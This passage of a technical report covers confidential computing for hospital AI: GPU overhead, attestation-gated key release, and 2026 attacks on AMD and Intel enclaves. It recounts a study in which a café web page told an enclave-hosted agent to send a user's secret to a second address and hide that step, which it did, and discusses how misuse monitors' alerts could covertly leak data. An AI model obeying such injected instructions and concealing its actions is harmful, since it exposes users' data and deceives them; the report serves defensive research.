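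Their other test is more useful for a hospital because it shows what happens as the server fills up. With the larger model and 32 requests in progress, half the requests waited more than 20.8 seconds for their first token in confidential mode, compared with 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode. The confidential server had reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second, while the ordinary one could still handle up to 1.01. A 17% loss of capacity can therefore make waits seven times longer if planners leave too little spare capacity. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15 to 25% extra.

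Schambach and colleagues used prompts and answers of 128 tokens each. They report that throughput differed by 62.8% with one request at a time and 35.0% with 64, but their own timings suggest smaller losses. With 64 requests, the time between tokens grew by 35.2%, which should reduce tokens per second by about 26%, not 35%. The figures make sense if the team, like Wang and colleagues, divided the difference by the confidential throughput. The losses would then be about 39% with one request and 26% with 64, which is still heavy. Scontain has no obvious reason to exaggerate them, since the paper promotes the company's software as adding almost no further slowdown.

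NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance with GPU protection on. In its own tests, performance fell by about 4% on average across 14 settings, and by 2% or less in only two of them. That is still a good result, but NVIDIA chose the model and used software that it had improved itself.

Asad and Grunseid ran the most detailed comparison. They changed only the confidential settings and kept the same server, disks and GPUs. They also restarted the machine between runs, after finding that leftover activity on a GPU had made a 2% loss look like 16%. They have a commercial interest in reporting a small loss, but they also report the configurations that performed badly, which help explain why the other studies' results differ.

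### The fixed cost of each command

To generate a token, the processor sends the GPU a long series of commands, each of which starts a small piece of the calculation. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command on a B200 took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. Most of the added delay comes from the protected route that every command has to take, however small it is. The encryption arithmetic used only 0.5% of processor time in a test with a real model.

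They then wrote a test program that imitates a language model producing one token for each of eight requests. The program performs five multiplications in each of 36 layers, plus one output calculation, so each step needs 181 commands. They ran it with separate commands and again with CUDA graphs, which record the whole series and send it as one command.

| How the program sent its commands | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Ratio |
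|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate commands | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 |
| One recorded series | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

Sending one series almost eliminated the slowdown, which is strong evidence that the commands cause it and the GPU's arithmetic does not. The size of the slowdown is harder to explain:

Predicted extra time: 181 × 12 µs = 2,172 µs

Measured extra time: 6,358 µs − 2,644 µs = 3,714 µs

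The measured difference works out to about 20.5 microseconds per command, and the prediction accounts for less than 60% of it. Asad and Grunseid don't explain the gap. They do call 12 microseconds a floor, and they measured about 31 on a server with eight GPUs in confidential mode, but the test program used only one GPU.

Part of the gap could come from losing the overlap between sending commands and running them. In ordinary mode, the processor can send the next command while the GPU works on the previous one, so most of the sending time doesn't lengthen the step. If confidential mode removed this overlap completely, a step would take 2,500 microseconds of GPU work plus 2,842 microseconds (181 × 15.7) of sending, or about 5,340 in total. That would still leave about 1,000 microseconds unexplained.

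The paper's check against real software is weaker than it looks because it calculates the number of commands from the slowdown itself. On vLLM, which groups only some of its commands, the output of a model with nine billion weights fell 33%, from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179, and each step took 2.28 milliseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid divide that delay by 12 microseconds per command, get about 185 commands and present this as confirmation. Any assumed time per command would fit the slowdown in this way. At 20.5 microseconds, for example, the result would be about 110 commands.

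### How stock software loses a third of its speed

A serving program also has to copy each new token from the GPU to the CPU. SGLang, another popular serving program, normally makes this copy while the GPU starts on the next token. In confidential mode, the standard version waits for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. On a model with eight billion weights, throughput fell by 34 to 39%. At the highest load, GPU utilisation dropped from 74% to 57%.

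The remedy is to have a separate worker do the copying so that the main program can continue. With this and related patches, the time per token fell from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about the same as in ordinary mode. Another model, with 72 billion weights, lost less than 1% of its performance at typical settings and 6.5% at worst. As of June 2026, the standard versions of the serving programs still lacked the change. A hospital that installs one of them without checking for it could need 50 to 65% more servers to do the same work.

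Stock software doesn't always run much slower in confidential mode. A model with 120 billion weights lost only 1.7 to 2.8% of its performance. Its design prevents the overlap even in ordinary mode, so confidential mode has little further effect. The relative slowdown is also smaller when steps are longer. An extra 2 milliseconds adds 44% to a 4.5-millisecond step but only 9% to a 22-millisecond step.

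The same arithmetic probably explains much of Schambach and colleagues' result. They ran a small, compressed model on a fast GPU with short prompts, so each step was brief and any fixed delay took up a large share of it. But this arithmetic doesn't fully explain why Chrapek and colleagues lost so much less with a model of similar size. The two teams used different serving software, and neither measured individual commands. Wang and colleagues didn't profile their system either, so the source of their 10 to 17% overhead remains unknown.

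### The cost of each byte between GPUs

When a model runs on several Blackwell GPUs, the hardware also has to encrypt everything they send each other. Asad and Grunseid found that this reduced the speed of bulk transfers by 11 to 18%. Small writes slowed more, with the delay rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. For operations that combine results from all the GPUs, the paper reports a 10% loss of speed, but its figures of 185 and 156 gigabytes per second imply a loss of nearly 16%.

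Sending more commands together doesn't help here, because the number of bytes stays the same. How much a service loses depends on how the model is divided. Under tensor parallelism, every GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs must combine their partial results at each layer. MiniMax-M2.7, with 229 billion weights, lost about 3% when divided this way among eight GPUs and 1.5% among four. The four GPUs still delivered 94% of the eight GPUs' throughput, so using four was also cheaper.

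The length of the answer matters even more, because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data while the model processes the prompt and little for each token it generates. With prompts of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. These figures come from single runs and could be off by about two percentage points. In repeated runs, the loss for long answers was around 3%.

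Triage is among the workloads with larger performance losses, because the model reads long notes and returns a short score. Asad and Grunseid's figure of 1 to 3% applies to services that write long answers, so the hospital should expect a larger loss if its model needs several GPUs. It could reduce the loss by dividing the model differently. In tests with 256-token answers, MiniMax-M2.7 used some tensor parallelism, and its loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000. The loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% for another model, which kept its attention layers whole on each GPU and distributed other parts. The models differed in other ways too, but the opposite trends fit the explanation.

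Protection slows training more than most inference because GPUs constantly exchange data during training. On eight B200s, training steps took 11% longer for one model and 13% longer for another. Asad and Grunseid summarise the slowdown as 10 to 13%, but that leaves out a run with more compressed numbers, which took 24% longer. The compression shortened the calculations but not the exchanges, so encryption affected a larger part of each step.

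### Startup, slow requests and multiple servers

Throughput tests usually begin after the model has loaded, so they leave out the loading time, which is much longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers from processor to GPU at 51.6 gigabytes per second in ordinary mode and 3.5 in confidential mode, though confidential mode reached about 10 in another of their tests. At these speeds, copying a 140-gigabyte model (70 billion weights at two bytes each) to the GPUs one after another would take about 3 seconds in ordinary mode and between 14 and 40 in confidential mode. Adding processor threads doesn't help, because each GPU's encryption runs on roughly one processor core at a time. The delay recurs whenever a service loads another model, so it matters mainly for services that switch models often.

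Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long a confidential virtual machine takes to start or how long attestation takes. Schambach and colleagues' figure of 1.16 seconds covers only attestation. Wang and colleagues report averages and medians but not the slowest few percent of requests, which may matter most in an emergency department. Confidential mode otherwise seems to add little overhead. On a B200, it reserved 700 megabytes of GPU memory and didn't increase power use.

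None of the five studies measured a model spread across several servers, as the largest models often are. Servers normally send data directly from one GPU's memory to another's over the network, but Hopper and Blackwell block this in confidential mode, so the data has to pass through both servers' processors, with encryption along the way. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier work in which this limited transfers to 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 in ordinary mode. The limit would also slow services that process prompts on one server and generate answers on another, because they have to move the stored context between servers.

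A standard called TDISP could remove the need for staging buffers between a guest's private memory and the GPU or network card, because it lets the guest admit a device to that memory over an encrypted PCIe link. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as an option for Blackwell when the processor, firmware and driver also support it. However, according to Gu and colleagues, both Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, and Linux gained its first support for encrypted PCIe links in February 2026.

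## Releasing data and keys only to verified workloads

Zero trust by itself can't stop a cloud administrator from copying a hospital's patient notes out of memory. But if the hospital stores its records encrypted and keeps the key, it decides who can decrypt them. Under attestation-gated key release, the hospital gives the key only to an enclave whose signed report shows that it is running an approved program on approved hardware.

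In zero trust terms, the enclave is the subject, the decryption key is the resource, and a key service makes and enforces the access decision. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* contrasts this with normal practice on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. There, the key service trusts the identity that Kubernetes gives a program, so whoever controls Kubernetes can give a false identity to their own program and collect the secrets. They can't forge an attestation report, because the chip signs it.

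For example, Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* shows customers how to attach a policy to a key when they create it. When a program requests the key, Microsoft's key service compares the claims in the attestation result with those in the policy. The sample policy includes conditions that the machine is an SEV-SNP guest and complies with Azure's rules. Machines running many different programs would meet both conditions, so a hospital would also need to specify the program's measurement.

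A key release policy should require a workload to meet every condition, not just reach a minimum total score. With a score, up-to-date firmware could compensate for a debugging mode that lets the host read the enclave's memory.

### One triage request from start to finish

Suppose the hospital encrypts each patient's file with a separate key, and the model company encrypts its weights. The cloud provider stores all the encrypted files, while the hospital and the model company each run a key service on their own machines. The steps below adapt a reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

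1. **Launch.** The operator starts a confidential virtual machine containing a loader, a general program that can fetch, decrypt and run a model. The loader holds no secrets, so the operator can safely read it.
2. **Attestation.** The loader creates a new key pair, checks the GPU's report and gets a report from the processor that includes the new public key.
3. **Weights.** The model company's key service checks the reports against its policy. It encrypts the weight key with the loader's public key and sends it back through the operator's network. Only the loader can decrypt it.
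4. **Model loading.** The loader decrypts the weights, computes their hash and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted link.
5. **Doctor's request.** A doctor asks for a triage score, and the hospital's policy engine approves her access to one patient's file.
6. **Patient's file.** The loader asks the hospital's key service for that patient's key. It sends a fresh report that also covers the hash of the loaded weights. The hospital applies its own policy and releases the key in the same way.
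7. **Answer.** The model reads the notes and scan inside the enclave. The loader encrypts the score for the doctor's application and erases the patient's key.

The hospital's policy could read as follows. Release this patient's key only if:

- the report's signature leads to Intel's root key, and the report contains the nonce that the hospital just sent;
- the firmware is recent enough, and debugging is off;
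- the loader's measurement is on the hospital's approved list;
- the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode;
- the hash of the weights matches the model that the hospital's doctors tested;
- the policy engine has approved a current session for this patient.

The model company needs the same checks on the hardware and loader, but it has no reason to check the doctor's laptop. It may want to check that the hospital has paid for its licence.

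| Problem | Weight key | Patient's key |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging is on | Withheld | Withheld |
| Someone has altered the loader | Withheld | Withheld |
| The GPU is in ordinary mode | Withheld | Withheld |
| The model company has switched to a version the doctors haven't tested | Released | Withheld |
| The doctor's laptop lacks a critical patch | Released | Withheld |
| The hospital's licence has expired | Withheld | Withheld, because the approved model never loaded |

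### Which program gets the key

A confidential virtual machine may run several programs, and its launch measurement doesn't necessarily distinguish between them. Confidential AI's system measures a whole Kubernetes machine at startup, before anyone knows which programs it will run. Two programs on that machine therefore have the same launch measurement, and a key service that checked only that measurement would give either program the other's secrets.

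Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary management command to enter a confidential virtual machine with full privileges. If the key service gives the key to the machine as a whole, the administrator can read it.

The EnclaveX system instead gives the key to one application. A module in the guest's operating system, which the launch measurement covers, hashes the running application and signs the hash. A key service in its own enclave checks the reports from the virtual machine and GPU, then the application's hash, before sending the key. EnclaveX also disables the guest's tools for copying memory, since the administrator could otherwise copy the released key from the application's memory.

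### Protecting the notes and the weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate confidential inference into two problems: protecting the user's data from the operator and, ideally, the model company, and protecting the model's weights from the operator and the user. A service can solve either problem without solving the other.

When a hospital buys a service that advertises enclaves, the provider may decrypt the hospital's notes at its own gateway before passing them to the enclave. The model weights may be safe, but the provider can read every note. To protect the notes, the hospital has to encrypt them so that only the enclave can decrypt them.

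The user may also be the operator. A model company might install its model in the hospital's own data centre, where the hospital controls the hypervisor and the building. The notes are then at little risk from outsiders, but the company's weights are on the hospital's machine.

Both owners must also trust the loader, which handles both secrets in readable form. Whoever builds it could make it leak the other party's secrets, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party inspect the source code and reproduce the build. They also suggest removing unnecessary third-party components, since a flaw in any of them could expose both secrets.

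### Pooling data from several owners

Several hospitals might pool records to study a disease that each rarely sees, and several banks might pool theirs to trace stolen money through their accounts. Each data owner can run its own key service, so the computation starts only when all of them have released their keys.

Even when the enclave works correctly, the result can reveal one owner's data to another. If two hospitals count patients who reacted badly to a drug and the enclave returns a total of 19, a hospital that contributed 12 knows the other contributed 7. To prevent this, the owners have to agree on which questions the program may answer, and perhaps on a minimum number of contributors.

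*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a way to check such agreements. An enclave signs a statement linking the model, the inputs and the rules on information flow to the output. The owners or a regulator can then verify that the agreed model produced the result under the agreed rules. The enclave creates a signing key, has the hardware attest to it once and uses it to sign later statements. This avoids requesting a hardware report for each owner, record and inference, which would be slow. Three hospitals with 1,000 records each and two inferences per record would need 6,000 reports. One signed statement can also cover a whole batch.

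This is a research design, not a service in use. Li, Ma and Yan (2026) deployed a narrower system on two rented Google Cloud machines and reported the results in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*. One party owns an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a public language model, and the other owns confidential prompts. Each checks the same enclave over its own connection before sending anything secret.

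The report's free field contains a hash of the nonce, the connection's public key, the party's role and several other details. A report made for the adapter's owner therefore doesn't match what the client expects.

Li and colleagues also address two ways in which an approved program could run the wrong model. The first is a file swap. A program may check a file's hash and then open the file again to load it, which gives the host time to replace it. Their loader keeps the checked bytes in protected memory and passes them directly to the model software. The second is an adapter that loads but does nothing. For an input *h*, each adapted layer computes:

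output = *W*₀*h* + *λB*(*Ah*)

*W*₀ holds the public weights, *A* and *B* hold the adapter, and *λ* sets the adapter's strength. If *λ* is 0, the adapter has no effect and the client gets answers from the public model, even though every file is correct. In tests on two models, outputs matched the public model's when *λ* was 0 and differed when it was 2.

On the smaller cloud machine, both parties' checks succeeded in all 144 sessions. On the larger one, the protected service and an unprotected version in the same virtual machine produced identical text in all 400 test dialogues for each of three models. Checking and encryption added about a quarter of a second per request. After receiving the adapter's key, the service took 9 to 29 seconds to get ready, depending on the model.

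Another reason the service was slow is that it ran entirely on a CPU. Requests to a model with eight billion weights took 11 seconds on average. In a separate comparison, an NVIDIA H20 GPU in confidential mode generated text almost 37 times as fast, but the GPU wasn't part of the two-party system. One computer ran the checks for both parties, so the experiment tested the protocol but not how two organisations would agree on a policy.

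### Logs, answers and updates

Programs often write part of their memory to a log or crash report, which may end up on a disk outside the enclave. Li and colleagues turned off crash dumps, consoles and swapping, which moves data from memory to disk. Diagnostic tools exist only in separate test versions with different measurements, so those versions can't get the key if the policy lists only the production version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if an enclave can get the weight key while in debug mode, an attacker can probably decrypt the weights outside an enclave too. These restrictions leave engineers with less diagnostic information when the triage service crashes on a particular scan.

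An enclave can't stop a model from revealing its training data in its answers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites work by Carlini and others, which extracted weights and training data from deployed models, as a reason for hardware isolation. Isolation stops a thief from copying weights out of memory. But someone who extracts data by asking questions is using the service as intended, so the enclave encrypts the answers and sends them as usual. The model company has to deal with that risk through its choice of training data, training methods and query limits.

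Even a harmless software update can stop a key from being released. Before one of Li and colleagues' tests, an automatic update changed three entries in the record of how the guest had started. The processor's firmware was fully up to date, but the check failed and the adapter's owner withheld the key. Withholding it was correct, since the key service can't distinguish a routine update from an attack. In a hospital, however, the same response could take the triage service offline overnight. It is safer for both parties to approve the new measurement first, then start the new version alongside the old one and move the patients' requests to it.

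They also have to remove the old measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack, in which an attacker starts a retired version of the enclave software with a known flaw. The hardware is genuine and the measurement was once valid, so a key service that still has the measurement on its list releases the key. The attacker then uses the flaw to take over the enclave.

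### A compromised key service

Anyone who controls the key service can decrypt the protected data without breaking the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the model company's administrator account at its cloud provider. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key policy to give themselves access, and decrypts the weights. The right to edit a key policy is therefore as sensitive as the key.

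They compare three places to put the service that holds the weight key:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Easy to connect to enclaves | The provider, or a thief with the customer's account, could get around the policy |
| A machine the model company controls | Takes the decision away from the cloud provider | The company has to build the service, verify reports correctly and secure the connection |
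| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, and the key may be lost when the enclave stops |

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels for weights effectively require the last option. The triage company could also keep its key service disconnected except when a server needs to load the model, and log every key release.

*EigenAI* (2026) splits the key among several services. Each service independently checks the enclave's report and releases only its own share, and the enclave combines the shares in memory. An attacker who takes over one service can't recover the key. Splitting the key helps most if different people run the services on different systems, because one stolen administrator account could otherwise give access to all of them.

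A key service can't take back a key it has released. If an attacker has the weight key and a copy of the encrypted weights, changing the policy doesn't help, and encrypting the weights again protects only future copies.

### AI agents that call outside tools

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using other software. A triage agent might retrieve an old scan, look up a drug in an outside database and message a specialist. Giving it the doctor's full access for the whole shift would violate least privilege.

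Under zero trust, the agent would instead request permission for each action. To retrieve the scan, it could get a credential to read one patient's images for two minutes. The drug lookup could allow drug names but no patient details, and the message could require the doctor's approval. Someone who stole the first credential could read only that patient's images, and only until it expired. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes similar controls for the company's always-on agents, including rules that users write and a separate check before an agent acts.

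These controls are still needed when the agent runs in an enclave. The enclave stops outsiders from reading the agent's memory, but the agent itself has to read the notes to do its job. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a leak by an agent running in an enclave on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. A user gave the agent a made-up secret reference number, told it not to send the number to outside services, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to open a second address with the secret in it and not to mention this step. The agent obeyed, then gave the user the opening hours.

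The agent was set up to treat web pages as data and not as instructions, but this didn't stop the attack. Attestation couldn't stop it either, because the attack changed what the agent read without changing its code, so its measurement stayed the same.

Lists of permitted tools or sites would not have blocked the second fetch either, because the user's request required the agent to fetch web pages and both addresses were on the same site. A check would have had to examine the address itself and recognise the secret in it.

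Shiina and colleagues propose making such leaks impossible to hide. In their system, CORDE, the agent can't send user data out until it has recorded the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log. The log runs in a separate enclave, encrypts its records and numbers each user's entries. When a user requests their entries, the log signs the latest number, so the user can detect a missing entry by counting from 1. The user also checks that the agent writes to that particular log, since a dishonest provider could run two genuine logs and show the user the one with fewer entries.

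The evaluation of CORDE covered 723 tasks with an average of 18.5 tool calls each. With CORDE, average task time rose from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside tools matched entries in the log. The agent completed only 13% of the tasks, both with and without CORDE, so the test is better evidence of how much time logging adds than of how a capable agent would behave.

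CORDE records a leak but doesn't prevent it, and someone has to read the log. At 18.5 calls per task, a hospital running 1,000 tasks a day would collect 18,500 entries daily. The hospital could search them automatically for patients' names, but a misled agent might encode a name in a form the search misses.

### Monitoring misuse without reading prompts

Encrypting prompts so that the provider can't read them also protects people who misuse a model, for example to plan a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, such as when an attacker disguises a threat as routine research. A monitor that checks each request and then discards it could miss these risks.

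According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic required business customers who wanted to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention. OpenAI, by contrast, announced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems review related interactions and staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Staff do review images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases.

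OpenAI's approach still creates some records. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of the technical guide by the consultancy Convective, the system encrypts flagged or sampled interactions and keeps them in the customer's own storage for 30 days. OpenAI also reserves the right to exclude particular models from zero retention for specific customers and keep their content in encrypted logs.

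The August announcement doesn't describe an enclave or attestation, so customers reading it have to take OpenAI's word for what the automated review does. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds its privacy infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* for using confidential computing and remote attestation to support safety checks without routine human access.

Both sides could use key release to enforce such an arrangement. The monitor would be part of the measured software and read prompts inside the enclave. The model company would withhold the weight key from any version without the monitor, so a customer couldn't remove it. The hospital would withhold the keys to patient data from any version that sent out more than an agreed alert.

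Even short alerts can reveal information. An alert with eight possible categories and four severity levels has 32 combinations, so it can carry up to 5 bits per review. A monitor designed to leak could send 5,000 bits in 1,000 reviews, enough for about 100 words of a patient's notes. Shiina and colleagues describe this build-up over repeated reviews as an open problem for OpenAI's system. A private audit could check the monitor's code for such leaks, whereas publishing the code would also let attackers practise evading the monitor.

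False alarms are also hard to identify. A doctor treating a poisoning might ask about lethal doses, and an alert that shows only a category and severity would look the same for a doctor as for a poisoner. OpenAI lets customers share the relevant content if they want to appeal, but that content is then no longer confidential from OpenAI.

Shiina and colleagues also tried having a second AI agent investigate from inside the enclave. After the café leak, the user gave the provider a summary with the secret removed. The second agent read the saved conversation, traced the leak to the web page and wrote a report that left out the secret. CORDE logged the report before sending it to the provider, so the user could check what it revealed. But the second agent is also a language model reading the malicious page, so it could be misled in the same way as the first.

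## Attacks by software that controls the host

Anyone who controls the hypervisor can read an ordinary virtual machine, but enclaves are supposed to keep data safe even when the hypervisor is hostile. In 2026, researchers published six attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP and one on Intel's TDX that don't require physical access to the server. In all seven, the attacker already controls the hypervisor, as a dishonest administrator or an intruder in the management console might.

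### StackWarp: breaking integrity without touching memory

A program uses an area of memory called the stack to store temporary values and the addresses it returns to after each subroutine. A register called the stack pointer holds the program's current position in the stack, and AMD's chips have a circuit called the stack engine that speeds up changes to this pointer. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) showed that a hostile host can use this circuit to move the stack pointer of a protected guest.

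The attack relies on hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two programs at once. If the attacker's program shares a core with the guest, the hypervisor can shift the guest's stack pointer by setting an undocumented control bit. SEV-SNP was designed on the assumption that the hypervisor's settings could not change the results of a guest's calculations. Its memory checks don't catch the attack because the guest is reading and writing its own memory, but at the wrong addresses.

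Theobald (2026) reports in *StackWarp*, a press release from the German security research centre CISPA, that the centre's researchers logged in to a protected guest without the right password, gained administrator rights and ran their own code in the core of its operating system. They also reconstructed a private key from signatures that the guest had computed incorrectly. The attack on integrity therefore exposed a secret, although the attacker never read the guest's memory. On the triage server, the same access would let an intruder read notes and change scores while the launch measurement stayed correct.

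The release gives no success rate, though the paper's title calls the manipulation deterministic. Zhang advises operators to install the updates and consider temporarily turning off hyperthreading for guests with strict integrity needs. AMD's attestation report shows whether hyperthreading is on, so a hospital could require it to be off before releasing a key.

### Four ways to mislead AMD's Secure Processor

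A modern server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by an internal network, which AMD calls the Infinity Fabric. The network carries memory traffic and the settings that control where that traffic goes. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, by a team at ETH Zurich, attributes a series of attacks on the network to the mistaken assumption that the Secure Processor's reads and writes always reach the right place. In an ordinary server, the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, set up the network, and everything else relies on them to do it properly. SEV-SNP treats both as hostile but still let them change some of the settings.

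Those writes matter because the Secure Processor sets up the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each page of memory. It also keeps each guest's measurement and a record of whether the customer has allowed debugging. Debugging lets the host read the guest's memory, so customers normally forbid it for production guests.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, April 2026) demonstrates an attack that changes the network's routes so that the Secure Processor's writes to the table never arrive. The Secure Processor finishes starting up as if the table were ready, and the attacker can then read and write a guest's memory at will and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports a 100% success rate (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

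The Secure Processor may change any setting on the internal network, while the hypervisor may change only some. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, May 2026) redirected the Secure Processor's ordinary memory writes to the settings the hypervisor may not change. This is called a confused deputy attack, because a component with authority uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. The team could then remove the barrier that keeps devices out of guest memory, forge reports and turn on debugging in a production guest. Forging reports and turning on debugging worked every time on the two processors tested, an EPYC 9334 and an EPYC 9135.

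Giersfeld and colleagues blame the changeable routes and a failure to follow least privilege, which zero trust applies to users. The Secure Processor attached its full authority to every memory access, even those that didn't need it. If it had used ordinary authority for ordinary writes, the redirected writes should have failed.

Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *Staleus*, found a setting that let the hypervisor turn off cache checks for the Secure Processor, which AMD relies on to protect guests. A processor core often keeps the latest value in its cache and updates main memory later, so other components normally check the caches when they read. With the check off, the Secure Processor accessed the right locations but read outdated values, and data leaving a cache could overwrite what the Secure Processor had just stored.

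Schlüter and Shinde used it to alter a guest's record and turn on debugging after the guest had passed attestation. The hospital would have seen a report with debugging off, released the patient's key, and had no sign that the host could now read the notes. The team reports a 100% success rate on an EPYC 9124 and an EPYC 9135. In its notice about the flaw, *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, AMD says exploitation depends on precise timing. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and only the researchers reported carrying out the attack.

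Mior also starts by diverting writes to the Reverse Map Table, but adds a way to bypass a check. The researchers believe that the Secure Processor reads the table back to confirm that its values arrived, so they sent the writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled, which could return the expected values. *Mior* (2026) reports that the startup checks passed while critical protections remained uninitialised.

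*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reports that the team then turned on debugging and could read and change a guest's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they copied a harmless guest's measurement into the record of a malicious one, and the Secure Processor signed a report describing the harmless program. A hospital's key service that received such a report would find an approved measurement and send a patient's key to a program written to steal it.

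Mior requires control of both the BIOS and the hypervisor, and a suitable device in the server. An outside intruder would find these conditions hard to meet, but a dishonest operator already controls the BIOS, and its AI servers are likely to contain graphics processors. The attack also worked when the server used ciphertext hiding, an optional AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even encrypted guest memory. The team tested only an EPYC 9135, from AMD's Zen 5 generation, but considers the previous two generations potentially affected.

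Mior worked on firmware from before and after the Fabricked fix, so fixing one of these flaws did not prevent the next. According to the ETH Zurich overview, the internal network has too many interacting settings for anyone to test exhaustively or verify formally. Intel and Arm chips may have similar problems. Staleus doesn't apply to them because they don't rely on the same kind of security processor, but Giersfeld and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied their internal networks for flaws like BreakFAST. Fewer attacks on these chips are known, but that could be partly because researchers have searched less.

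### Skyfall: data left in the cache

Skyfall, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, attacks confidentiality directly. A processor's cache has several slots where a value might be, and AMD's chips save time by guessing the slot from a short hash of the memory address. Two addresses can have the same hash, in which case the processor may briefly use data from the wrong address before a full check corrects the error. This can leave measurable traces.

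*SKYFALL* describes gaps in AMD's fixes for earlier attacks of this kind, which became public in July 2025. One gap appears when the hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start. By then, the processor has loaded part of the guest's saved state into the cache, and it skips the usual cleanup, leaving data that an attacker could steal.

The team recovered a guest's saved register values and, from a test machine, a disk-encryption key. They made the key easier to get by changing the guest's operating system so that it paused while the key was in a register. A real attacker would have to find that moment by advancing the guest one step at a time with a known technique, SEV-Step. The demonstration is therefore weaker evidence of a practical theft than Mior's 1,000 successes, though it does show that protected values leaked. The Hacker News gives no success rate for Skyfall.

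### TDXRay: recovering prompts from memory access patterns

A side channel reveals data indirectly, through signals such as timing or the places in memory that a program uses. The host can't read a protected guest's memory, but it still manages that memory and shares the processor's caches with the guest. It may therefore learn which parts of memory the guest accessed without seeing their contents.

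A host can infer more about the text given to a language model if it sees which cache lines the tokeniser reads, rather than only which pages. The tokeniser converts text into numbered tokens. Suppose it finds each word in a table with 128,000 entries of 16 bytes, and the host knows the table's layout because the software is public. A 4,096-byte page holds 256 entries, so a host that learns the page narrows the word to 256 possibilities. A 64-byte cache line holds only four. If the tokeniser reads a line containing "chest", "violin", "ledger" and "Tuesday", then one containing "pain", "orbit", "carpet" and "seven", there are 16 possible pairs, of which only "chest pain" is likely in a hospital note.

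In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built tools that trace a TDX guest's memory use at both levels of detail. Their workloads included language-model inference, and they reconstructed users' prompts to Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 by observing the tokeniser. Their tests included credit card details and US Social Security numbers. They also recovered an encryption key on an Intel Xeon 6736P from a version of AES that uses lookup tables, a standard test for cache side channels.

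TDX's usual defences don't prevent this attack, because it neither reads nor changes the guest's memory. Protection on the GPU doesn't help either, because the tokeniser normally runs on the CPU before the GPU receives anything.

### What encrypted traffic reveals about a chat

An eavesdropper can learn something about a chat without controlling the host. Ordinary encryption hides the content of a message but not its approximate length or when it was sent. If the triage service sends its answer as a single word without padding, "routine" is one byte longer than "urgent" when encrypted, so anyone watching the connection could tell the two apart.

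Longer answers leak in a similar way, because many services send them a few tokens at a time. CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic* reports that Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or collected traffic from 28 language models, with more than 21,000 queries for each, and trained classifiers to recognise sensitive topics from packet sizes and timing. The method identifies only the subject of a conversation, but that could reveal that a patient had asked about HIV. An enclave can't prevent this because the packets have already left it. The service can reduce the leak by padding answers to a common length or sending tokens in larger groups.

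### Who has to prevent side channels

AMD and Intel place most of the responsibility for side channels on software developers. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) classes the techniques as known, documented and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It recommends constant-time algorithms, whose running time doesn't depend on secret data, and memory accesses that don't depend on secrets. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) similarly says that developers can mitigate the attack in software inside the enclave by following Intel's guidance.

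The advice works well for cryptography. Programmers can replace a table-based version of AES with one that uses the processor's built-in AES instructions, and many applications can share the result. The advice could also work for the tokeniser in the example, because reading the whole table for every lookup would hide which entry the program needed. The table is about 2 megabytes, so a thousand lookups would read about 2 gigabytes, which a server processor can do in well under a second.

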